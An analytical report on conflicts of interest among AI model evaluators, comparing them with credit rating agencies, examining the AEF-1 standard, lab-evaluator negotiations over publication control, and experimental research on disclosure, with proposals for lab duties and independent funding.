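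Another part of the rule, described in the SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019), deals directly with ratings shopping and applies only to structured products such as CDOs. An agency hired to rate a new product lists it on a password-protected website. The bank or other company arranging the deal must simultaneously post on a second website everything it gives the hired agency. Other registered agencies can use both sites for free. To prevent idle browsing, the rule lets an agency that looks up ten or more products in a year keep its access only if it rates at least 10 percent of them.

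The SEC hoped its rule would lead agencies that hadn't been hired to publish their own ratings, and that this would make the hired agencies more careful. Such a rule is less necessary for ordinary corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P already rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds publicly issued in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, and can do so from public accounts. A company can refuse to pay for a bad rating but can't stop the agency from publishing it, whereas the seller of a CDO could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the information needed to produce it.

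### Did the rules work?

The evidence on the rules is thin and not very encouraging. An industry group told the SEC that very few unhired agencies had asked for access to the websites. The group's members included issuers, which have to maintain those websites, so it had an interest in calling the rule ineffective. But the SEC directed its staff to evaluate the rule further. Part of the problem may be that an unhired agency gets the documents free but has nobody to pay for the analysis. At the end of 2018, the three largest agencies still accounted for about 95 percent of outstanding ratings.

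Agencies have also broken rules on separating sales from analysis. In 2013, a year before the SEC adopted its present ban, examiners found that four smaller agencies had not separated their analytical and business divisions (Carrier Management, 2013). One large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods. In the 2024 examinations, staff still found weaknesses in how agencies handled conflicts. They think competitive pressure is stronger for private ratings because only the issuer or selected investors see these ratings, so outsiders can't scrutinise them.

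The evidence on government debt is more encouraging. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that greater regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to gain market share. This suggests that supervision can help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any of the rules described here.

### How far AI models resemble bonds

Before a release, an AI lab is much like a bank with a new CDO. It chooses which evaluators see the model, gives them the information they need, and can use others next time. Once the model is on sale, it is more like an ordinary corporate bond, because anyone who can afford the test can publish a bad score without the lab's permission. Choosing its evaluators therefore benefits the lab most around launch day, or when it releases a model only to selected partners.

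Reputation should be a better safeguard with AI reviewers than with bond raters, because users can quickly contradict a review. But labs also replace their models quickly, so by the time users agree that a model was overrated, few readers may remember who praised it.

Informal AI scores have no legal force. No regulator requires companies to buy only models above a certain leaderboard rank, so buyers have less reason to welcome inflated scores than an insurer whose capital requirement depends on a rating. But scores can affect markets without legal backing. When John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in 1909, no regulation relied on them, and public information largely explained them. Even so, *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that yields rose on bonds Moody had rated lower than their market prices implied.

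Many informal evaluators are unpaid, so the finding about S&P's fees doesn't apply to them directly. They may still want early access, credits or a job, which a lab can offer or withhold much as an issuer can with its business. Reputation may also restrain hobbyists less than it restrains agencies, because someone who earns nothing from a benchmark has no future fees to lose. Many hobbyists care about being right anyway, but Becker and Milbourn's explanation doesn't depend on that kind of motive, so it provides no evidence of how strong the motive is.

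### Which lessons carry over

Some of the American rules fit only evaluators with staff and several customers. Artificial Analysis could separate the people who sell its services from those who choose its tests, but a blogger who works alone can't. A 10 percent limit on revenue from any one client would be hard for a young company whose main customers are a few labs. The SEC faced this problem with the rating agency KBRA and gave it a temporary exemption. Evaluators could easily apply a $25 limit to dinners, but applying it to credits would rule out most large benchmark runs.

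Charging readers instead of labs would probably be no easier for AI evaluators than charging investors was for rating agencies. If photocopiers made it hard to sell ratings to investors, screenshots would make it even harder to sell a leaderboard to the public.

Performance records are much easier to adopt. An evaluator can keep a dated list of launch-day verdicts and check a few months later which ones other testers have confirmed. AI evaluation has no outcome as clear as a default, so the evaluator should decide in advance what would count as a mistake. A reviewer who calls a model the best for coding, for example, could name the tasks and competing models that the claim covers.

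The most useful lesson from credit rating is to give evaluators the lab did not choose the same access as those it did. Suppose a lab gives five reviewers two weeks with an unreleased model. Someone outside the lab could pick five more, perhaps by lot, and the lab could give them the same version for the same two weeks, with the same advice on settings. If only the reviewers the lab chose praised the model, readers would have reason to suspect that it had picked friendly ones, although two groups of five could also differ by chance. Praise from both groups would be more convincing, so a lab with a good model would stand to gain from the arrangement.

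The American experience suggests that free information alone may not be enough. Evaluators the lab doesn't usually invite would also need credits, on the same terms as those it does. In return, they could agree to publish at least some results, a condition like the SEC's 10 percent requirement, so that nobody takes part only to see the model early.

A lab could reasonably limit early access to reduce the risk of leaks, or because a model has dangerous abilities. It could still publish its advice on settings and a list of everyone who had early access on release day. Griffin and colleagues describe a theory that ratings shopping would do little harm if investors could see which agencies a seller had asked, because they could draw their own conclusions from the missing ratings. Similarly, if readers knew that ten people had tested a model early and only six had published anything, they could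 wonder about the other four and ask them why they hadn't. Some may just have been busy.

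## Do the standards for professional AI evaluators fit hobbyists?

Professional AI evaluators have mostly had to write their own standards, unlike rating agencies, which follow rules written by a regulator. The best-known set is AEF-1, published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. A hobbyist could quickly meet most of its conditions on independence. But AEF-1 suits organisations with staff, contracts and confidential access, and it does not cover some of the ties that matter most for a person working alone.

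The Forum's members evaluate AI models themselves. One of them, the non-profit Transluce, founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1 therefore comes from people who know the practical difficulties well but also have an interest in rules that they can already meet.

### What AEF-1 forbids and what evaluators only have to disclose

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is about 19 pages long, including a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation.

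The standard contains two firm bans. The lab whose model is being evaluated (the "system provider") must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must not accept funding that depends on the results. SecureBio, a Forum member that tests models for biological risks, lists both among the ways it meets the standard.

Neither ban rules out an ordinary fee. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments for free, and its public reports disclose which. An evaluator could even earn all its income from such fees, as long as the lab pays the same for a bad result and doesn't control the organisation. But the lab can still hire someone else next time, which is the main weakness of the issuer-pays model in credit rating.

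For most other ties, disclosure is enough. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, including any stake a competitor of the lab holds in them. They must say whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the lab or a direct competitor, and they must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, for example, bars anyone who works for a lab, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that lab's systems. This includes interests held through a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant. Transluce also publishes the share of its revenue that comes from labs and their employees. In 2025 it received nothing directly from labs, but 32 percent of its revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from that of OpenAI employees. All of this money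 came as unrestricted donations.

The remaining conditions concern the work itself. According to SecureBio, evaluators need enough access to the model to judge it, and should say publicly if they didn't get it. They should choose their own methods and control the analysis and the text. They should also publish enough detail for readers to interpret the results, and if they remove sensitive information, they should say whether this affects the conclusions.

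### How professional evaluators apply the conditions

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 shows how much can depend on the wording of a question. METR answered "No" to a question about simultaneous employment, which was accurate even though one team member had job talks with Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no money from Anthropic but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. On its website, METR lists five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that have given it access and tokens. It uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A strict newspaper editor might call some of this help a gift, but METR gets it from several competing labs, so it depends less on any one of them.

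Editorial control is harder to describe with a yes or no. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could say when this had happened and whether any finding depended heavily on what was removed. Anthropic said it redacted extensively to keep other labs from getting information that could speed up their work. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still couldn't check the missing evidence, but they knew roughly how much they were taking on trust.

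Anthropic had a larger part in the text of an earlier evaluation. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) explained that it wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could then review and edit it, and that METR approved the final version. Anthropic also supplied much of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR could refuse to approve a sentence it thought was false, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed or whether the draft was harsher.

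The same uncertainty applies to the August 2026 investigation of OpenAI by METR and another research group, Redwood Research. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI. They also stated that, apart from the exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. Careful investigators want a company's comments because they can correct mistakes, but the resulting changes can also soften a report without removing any facts.

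SecureBio deals with part of this problem by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate. Labs see SecureBio's reports in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable.

### The dispute over who controls publication

In September 2026, several labs called for "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside a lab with about as much access as an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence."

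Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) described much tougher private negotiations, citing two people familiar with the talks. Both labs wanted significant control over publication because they feared that evaluators' staff could take trade secrets to competitors. The measures discussed included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

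Labs have good reason to worry, because an evaluator with an employee's access can learn things competitors would pay a lot to know. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information labs most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A rule that protects all trade secrets would therefore let a lab remove evidence about risk, even if it acted in good faith. Barring evaluators from working at two labs at once could also make them more dependent on the one that lets them in.

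Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

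The negotiations were also still under way. The two sources said both labs had wanted strict control until at least October 5, but one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. The report is therefore good evidence of what the labs asked for but weaker evidence of what evaluators finally accepted.

Anthropic distinguishes between old and new evaluators. A lab that trusts METR after years of working with it has no such history with a stranger who runs a benchmark at home. If labs gave hobbyists confidential access on the same principle, hobbyists would face the strictest terms and have the least power to refuse them.

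### The September letter and Anthropic's contract with Accenture

The AI Evaluator Forum had set out its own terms in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter dated September 18, 2026. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis.

The letter is stricter than AEF-1 in several ways. Frontier labs should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, or have "other significant commercial business" with it. Labs should limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators publish their findings and evidence. Labs could remove only material that would harm critical interests such as security, privacy or intellectual property, and only through a time-limited process. The signatories also want protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues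 after an unflattering report.

On the same day, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

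Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer funding from a shared pool or from governments, but said neither existed yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on other commercial business, although the letter doesn't define "significant."

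Accenture may want to keep its evaluation contract, but Anthropic may also want to keep Accenture as a very large customer, so it isn't obvious which has more leverage. Nothing published shows that either interest has changed a finding. Still, Anthropic chose and pays its evaluator, as a bond issuer does with a rating agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to company-selected assessors for this reason and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund assessors.

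### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's members are not independent either. In the first of two blog posts, published on November 28, 2026, he argued that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics before he co-founded Guidelight, a Forum member. Bak-Coleman asked how people would feel about an oil-company evaluator with similar connections.

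People involved in AEF-1 responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to the standard. He read it and published five criticisms on December 3, along with an invented story. In the story, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there, and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company, and the father's charity funds the new organisation. During an evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. He also worries about losing future access, so he writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

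He is probably right about the specific questions. But AEF-1 also has a general condition that evaluators disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and the man in the story would clearly break it. The condition's weakness is that the evaluator decides which conflicts are relevant. Someone with a conflict may overlook it or prefer not to mention it, and a specific question makes it harder to do either.

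The criticism about recent jobs and job offers holds up best, because someone who left the lab the previous Friday could accurately answer "No." Adding a look-back period, such as the 48 months used by the journal PNAS, would add little burden for evaluators, since they would only have to disclose past work and could still hire people with experience. METR disclosed the job talks, which shows that evaluators can disclose more than the question requires, but a standard shouldn't rely on them to do so.

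**Competitors' stakes.** AEF-1 bans the lab under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly ban the lab's competitors from doing so. If Lab B controlled an evaluator that reports on Lab A, the evaluator would have to disclose any shares Lab B owned, but the evaluation could still qualify as independent. Bak-Coleman's real example, Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, is much milder, since nobody has shown that it gives Anthropic any control. The Forum's letter would close this gap for embedded evaluators, because it says that frontier labs in general should not own or govern them.

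Bak-Coleman's third criticism, about family, friends and colleagues, is partly a problem of which relationships to count. The questions about shares and jobs could easily cover siblings and parents, but friends and former colleagues are much harder to include. In a field this small, almost every experienced evaluator knows people at the large labs, so nearly everyone would answer "Yes" and readers would learn little. A narrower question could ask whether anyone on the team has a close personal relationship with someone who worked on the model.

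He also argues that AEF-1 can't stop labs from using future access as leverage. This is true of any standard that binds only evaluators, because labs decide whom to invite. The people who signed the Forum's letter evidently share his concern, since they asked for protection from retaliation.

METR's dealings with Anthropic offer some evidence that labs don't always drop evaluators who criticise them. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the analysis behind it. In August, Anthropic let METR begin eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR criticised Anthropic again in the resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks had been low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning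 threshold. But METR is well known, so dropping it would have attracted far more attention than dropping a hobbyist.

A donor who owns shares in a lab may gain or lose from an evaluator's findings, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets such stakes go undisclosed. Transluce's policy partly addresses this objection, but it counts donors as lab employees only if they worked for a lab when they donated. A donor who had left the lab a year earlier and kept the shares would not count, nor would an investor who had never worked there.

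Bak-Coleman expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that some former lab employees have sold their shares. He replies that the structure matters more than any person's intentions, because the public has to trust the evaluator. This is a fair point about trust, but it doesn't show that any donor has influenced a result. If evaluators refused money from every donor with a stake in AI, many would probably have to rely more on fees from labs. Disclosing donors' large holdings would at least let readers judge for themselves.

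Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 ignores most of the research on conflicts of interest in other fields, and that its 39 references are nearly all about AI. He notes that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers the same subject in about a page. A hobbyist might spend longer on AEF-1's paperwork than on a small benchmark, though its length isn't a serious fault for an organisation with staff to read it.

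### AEF-1 applied to a one-person benchmark

Suppose a programmer runs a coding benchmark alone in the evenings. Lab A gives the programmer $3,000 in credits a year and early access under an NDA. Lab B gives $1,000 in credits. The programmer spends another $1,000 on testing models from other labs and publishes one ranking of all the models.

| Condition in AEF-1 | The programmer's position | Fit |
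|---|---|---|
| No funding that depends on results | Both labs gave credits without conditions | Easy to meet |
| No control by the lab | Neither lab owns or manages anything, but Lab A supplies 60 percent of the budget | Met, with a gap |
| Publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy | A paragraph on the website is enough, but nobody else can take over a conflicted evaluation | Half makes sense |
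| Disclose potential conflicts | Can list the credits and any shares, and the NDA if its terms allow | Usually easy to meet |
| Disclose competitors' stakes in the evaluator | There is no company to own | Makes no sense |
| Say whether staff also work for the lab or a direct competitor | The only "staff" member has a day job elsewhere | Met, with a gap |
| Have enough access, or say so | Can buy access after release, but depends on Lab A before it | Met after release |
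| Control the methods and text | Yes, unless the NDA gives Lab A approval | Depends on the NDA |
| Explain methods and results | Can publish everything about released models | Easy to meet |
| Say whether missing information affects the conclusions | Seldom needed after release, and may be forbidden before it | Depends on the NDA |

The programmer does well on paper. Someone who tests only released models through an ordinary paid account would do even better, because most of the difficult answers concern early access or free usage. AEF-1 has elaborate conditions on redaction because professional evaluators see information that the public can't. Those conditions don't affect a hobbyist who hasn't seen anything confidential.

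The first gap involves Lab A's credits. If the lab withdrew them, the programmer would have to spend $4,000 a year instead of $1,000 to keep the ranking unchanged. Few people would call this financial control, since Lab A can't give the programmer orders, but $3,000 is a large share of a hobbyist's budget. The lab's leverage is limited, though, because its credits pay only for tests of its own models, and withdrawing them might remove those models from the ranking.

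Hobbyists' day jobs are probably a bigger gap in the standards. Professional evaluators usually earn their living from evaluation, so it makes sense to ask whether they also work for a lab. Most hobbyists earn their living from other work, and their employer may buy from a lab or sell products built on its models. The checklist's question covers only labs and their direct competitors, so a hobbyist with such an employer would accurately answer "No." Ben Hylak, for example, mentioned his company's GPT-5 agent in his review of the model, but the question in AEF-1 would not have required him to.

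METR obtained the right to tell readers when Anthropic had removed something, and readers learned a lot from the one sentence METR wrote about it. The programmer will more likely receive a standard NDA and an invitation that expires in a few days. If the NDA forbids any mention of withheld results, or of the NDA itself, the programmer can't sign it and also meet AEF-1. Asking Lab A to change the NDA may be awkward, but it is much easier before signing than after a bad result.

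The programmer works alone, so they also can't use METR's remedy, a check by a colleague. In their policy, they can only promise to skip an evaluation or ask an outsider to repeat it. A reviewer who writes first impressions can't ask an outsider to repeat the evaluation, so they can only skip it.

Finally, AEF-1 concerns one evaluation of one lab's system, while the programmer ranks many labs. Lab B's credits seem harmless in a report on Lab B's model, as long as readers know about them. In a ranking, the programmer could spend those credits on extra runs of Lab B's models, so readers would also need to know how they were spent.

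Bak-Coleman found many of his examples by comparing evaluators' published answers with staff biographies and company announcements. Readers could check the programmer's answers the same way if the programmer published the benchmark under a real name. Many hobbyists use pseudonyms, often for good reasons, such as an employer who dislikes publicity. They can answer every question in AEF-1 truthfully, but readers cannot check where they work.

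## What rules should apply to informal evaluators?

The four main ways to handle informal evaluators' conflicts of interest are to rely on their reputations, require them to disclose their ties, forbid some ties, or put duties on labs instead. Disclosure is the least burdensome rule, but in some experiments it made advice worse. It seems to work best when the adviser can refuse the tie and readers can check both the disclosure and the work.

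### Leaving it to reputation

The case for having no rules is that a reviewer who keeps praising bad models will lose readers. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tested a version of this idea in a laboratory with 72 people. Half were advisers, who looked at pictures of two jars of coins and estimated each jar's value. The rest were clients, who chose an adviser, read the estimates and picked a jar. An adviser earned $0.75 from each client who chose them, plus $0.50 if the client then picked Jar A. Clients rated their advisers from one to five stars, and later clients saw the averages.

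The advisers' estimates systematically favoured Jar A only when clients knew about the bonus for it, and those clients didn't fully allow for the bias. Deck and Tracy conclude that reputation can control a conflict of interest and that disclosing the conflict can undo this benefit.

There were only 18 advisers in each version of the experiment, and each earned more from being chosen than from steering a client to Jar A. A hobbyist who earns nothing from readers and hopes for a job at a lab has more to gain from favoring the lab than from attracting readers. Clients also learned after every round what their jar was worth and roughly what the other one was worth.

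Readers of AI benchmarks seldom get such feedback. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time. Reputation can therefore discipline someone who reviews a famous model that thousands of people use, but it does much less to discipline someone who reports results on a benchmark that nobody else has run.

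### Three disclosure statements

Readers who can't check an evaluation's results can still learn who had a stake in them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators of all kinds disclose their relationship with the developer. It doesn't specify the wording, and existing disclosure statements vary widely.

Willison (2025) modelled his disclosures on those of the writer Molly White. He lists sponsors, advertisements, revenue from Twitter, and past support from GitHub and Mozilla. He also discloses that labs frequently invite him to previews, often under an NDA or embargo, and that these often come with free credits and event invitations. He says he has taken no payments from labs except a fee from OpenAI for the GPT-5 preview. According to Willison, the fee was for his time, and OpenAI asked for no control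 over his later writing apart from the embargo.

The page doesn't state the size of that fee, the value of each lab's credits, who his consulting clients are or whether he owns shares in any lab. He promises to disclose a client in the relevant post if there is a conflict, so readers depend on his judgment of what counts as one. He introduces his list of labs with the word "include," so a lab missing from it may still have given him something. He fills some of these gaps in individual posts, as he did with Nvidia's computer.

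Mollick ends his GPT-5 review in One Useful Thing with a 33-word note. In it, he says he takes no money from labs, has no agreements with them except NDAs, and doesn't show them his posts. The review opens by mentioning his early access, so readers know his main tie to the lab, and the note lets them rule out fees, sponsorship contracts and lab approval of the text.

The note doesn't cover travel, events or shares, and it's unclear whether "money" includes free usage. Mollick also writes that he doesn't show labs his posts "before I write them." He presumably means before he publishes them, but read literally, he could still show a lab a finished draft. A short statement has to be worded carefully because readers have no other information to rely on.

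The fullest of the three statements is in *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), which tested eleven AI systems on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts and databases. All three authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses and competes with some of the companies it ranked. Iterate.ai paid the full $245.99 cost of running the models. No vendor supplied credits, discounts, free usage or early access, and none heard about the study in advance or had a chance to reply before publication.

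This shows readers that the authors' employer might gain if competitors scored badly. Stenstrom and colleagues left Iterate.ai's own products out of the ranking but concede that doing so doesn't solve the problem, because the company had built the tasks by testing its own systems. They also admit that readers can't disprove results based on secret questions. They don't say whether Iterate.ai is a customer of the companies it ranked, or whether the authors own shares in them.

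Not informing vendors prevented them from influencing the study, but it also prevented them from pointing out mistakes. One model scored 26 through one hosting company, and 62 and 68 through two others. The researchers later found on their own that the first host accepted only four images per request, while some tasks needed thirteen, but a hobbyist might have missed this. Sending a vendor the settings and the failed requests, without the draft or the ranking, would let it report such faults without giving it any say over the conclusions.

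### Does disclosure work?

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can fail to protect people from biased advice. People discount the advice too little even when they know about the conflict, and advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing it.

Their coin-jar experiment, described in detail in Cain's dissertation, involved 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Advisers, who knew that each jar held between $10 and $30, examined it closely and suggested a value. Estimators read one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and then made their own estimate.

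The researchers paid every estimator for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy and paid others more if the estimator guessed too high. About half of the estimators advised by the second group saw a note about this incentive in large bold type directly under the adviser's suggestion.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
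|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimators' average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled advisers' exaggeration. Estimators discounted the suggestions by about $2.50 more, but the suggestions were $4 higher, so the estimates were less accurate.

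The result is harder to interpret because most students undervalued the coins. Inflated advice therefore moved their estimates in the right direction, and an undisclosed conflict did no measurable harm. The researchers ran a second experiment with 261 people, this time using house prices, which participants could judge better. Disclosure affected the two sides' earnings much as it had in the first experiment.

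Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons advisers might give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less need to restrain themselves because people have been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it. A reviewer who has just disclosed $2,000 in credits might feel less need for restraint without noticing.

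Even a blunt warning may not help the audience much. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some read that the person who suggested the figure wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings did not significantly change their answers.

#### When advisers can refuse the conflict

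The coin-jar advisers couldn't avoid their conflict, but an AI evaluator can usually turn down a fee or free credits. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested whether having that choice matters. Advisers knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled, while the people they advised saw only nine of the dots. When every adviser had to accept a scheme that rewarded overestimates, disclosure again made the advice less accurate. The advice was on average 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 dots too high without it.

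The result reversed when advisers could refuse the scheme, mainly because disclosure led more of them to avoid the conflict. Sixty-three percent of advisers accepted the scheme when it would stay secret, compared with 33 percent when they had to disclose it. The average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 dots too high with it, and the share of people who got the answer right rose from 14 to 35 percent with disclosure.

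In a further experiment with 248 advisers, 39 percent accepted the conflict of interest when nobody would know, 16 percent when they had to disclose it and 23 percent when disclosure was optional. Optional disclosure worked fairly well, but the researchers told people whenever an adviser had chosen to disclose nothing. A blog's readers can't tell whether an evaluator who mentions no ties has any, unless evaluators normally say when they have none.

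#### Experiments that favour disclosure

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review other experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. Koch and Schmidt found that it did so when advisers could build reputations, and Church and Kuang found the same when clients could punish bad advice. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can decrease or increase bias, depending on whether people think the setting puts clients or self-interest first.

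Cain and Banker object that advisers in many of these experiments knew the right answer, or a narrow range around it, so those who gave bad advice were lying. Real advisers can be biased and still believe what they say. Cain has a stake in this debate because he co-authored the original study, but the objection is a good one, and it also applies to the dot experiment.

AI evaluators differ in the same way. A benchmark author who publishes every answer is like an adviser whose lies others can catch, while a reviewer who calls a model "great for coding" has at least as much room for honest bias as the coin-jar advisers had. Disclosure alone will therefore probably help least with first impressions, which are also the hardest for readers to check.

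Of the settings researchers have studied, blogs are the closest to AI reviewing. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, ran a field study and five experiments with blog posts. Readers who saw a short, clear disclosure trusted the blogger more than readers who saw none, because they took it as a sign of expertise. They also thought better of the recommendation and the sponsor. A disclosure such as "I had early access" could easily have the same effect, since an invitation from a lab sounds like an honour. A disclosure that lists what the lab provided and what it could control may sound less flattering.

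### Forbidding some ties

A ban removes the conflict, so readers don't have to adjust for it. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers who gained from accuracy made suggestions within a dollar of what they privately believed, while the suggestions of advisers who disclosed a conflict were always much further from their beliefs. But bans are hardest on people without money, as the New York Times' rule against free travel shows, and a hobbyist who has to refuse credits may leave out the most expensive models.

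Bans make the most sense for ties that don't help anyone test a model. Evaluators lose nothing useful if they can't let a lab approve their text, take payment that depends on their verdict, or own shares in the labs they rank. Early access and credits make tests possible, so evaluators should generally be allowed to accept them if they disclose them.

Some benchmarks don't need credits. Stenstrom and colleagues tested all eleven systems for less than $250, although they ran each one only once and so can't say how much each system's score would vary between runs.

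### Putting duties on labs

It may be easier to change what labs do than what reviewers do, because there are only a few large labs but thousands of reviewers. Labs also have the most complete records. On release day, a lab could publish a list of everyone who had early access or received more than a small amount of credits. Readers could then check a reviewer's statement against the list, and researchers could study whether access is associated with more favorable reviews, as they have studied drug companies' payments to doctors.

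A list from the lab may also influence readers differently from a reviewer's own disclosure. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019) found in *Insinuation Anxiety* that people who hear about an adviser's conflict of interest worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation. The worry was weaker when an outside source disclosed the conflict. The worry probably matters little to someone reading a blog alone, but it could matter to a company that asks a well-known developer in person which model to buy.

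Laws that publish drug companies' payments to doctors have had mixed results. Deck and Tracy cite research finding that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. After the federal law, however, companies paid more money to fewer doctors. If lists of what AI labs give testers were published, the labs might likewise drop many small testers and give more to a few prominent ones.

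Some testers, such as those who use pseudonyms, would have good reasons to stay off a list. A lab could count them without naming them ("42 early testers, 5 of them unnamed"), as long as it names anyone who publishes a review.

A lab's second duty would be to attach no conditions to access or credits beyond an embargo and ordinary confidentiality. The lab would not choose the tests or approve what testers write, and its NDA would let them disclose that the NDA exists and publish unfavorable results after the model's release.

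The third would be equal access at release, meaning anyone could buy the model through the API on the day reviews appear, under terms that allow benchmarking. Stenstrom and colleagues found no explicit ban on comparative research in the public terms of the companies they named, including OpenAI and Anthropic. But one hosting company's terms prohibited benchmarking, so the researchers withheld its name and made no claims about its performance.

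The main weakness of all three duties is that labs would have to accept them voluntarily or a government would have to impose them. Labs could also reasonably refuse equal access to models with dangerous abilities. Still, one large lab could start publishing its list on its own, and its competitors might then have to explain why they didn't publish theirs.

### Paying for tests without choosing the tester

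Published lists would show who gets a lab's money, but the lab would still choose the recipients. Several proposals for professional evaluators would take that choice away from the lab.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading AI company could pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay assessors, and rotate them so that none depended on one company for long. The plan relies on companies agreeing to join, and they could presumably leave.

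The Federation of American Scientists proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would pay an industry fee to fund this, but companies that expected bad results would have the most reason to stay out.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes compulsory fees, which a fund administrator would collect. A committee would match qualified evaluators to the work. A company could challenge an assignment by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found.

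This separates payment from the verdict most completely. It also needs new laws and several institutions that, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge, don't exist yet. These researchers work for evaluation organisations, which could benefit from compulsory funding.

They also use Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, to explain why a voluntary fund is fragile. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and the board members' contracts are with the trust rather than Meta. But the board still relies on Meta for more money when the trust runs low.

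#### A credit fund for hobbyists

These schemes would do little for a person who tests models at home, because they pay for formal assessments by approved organisations. The closest to an exception is Kalkar and colleagues' plan, which includes a budget for open, time-limited grants to new entrants. A simpler fund could pool credits and would need no new law.

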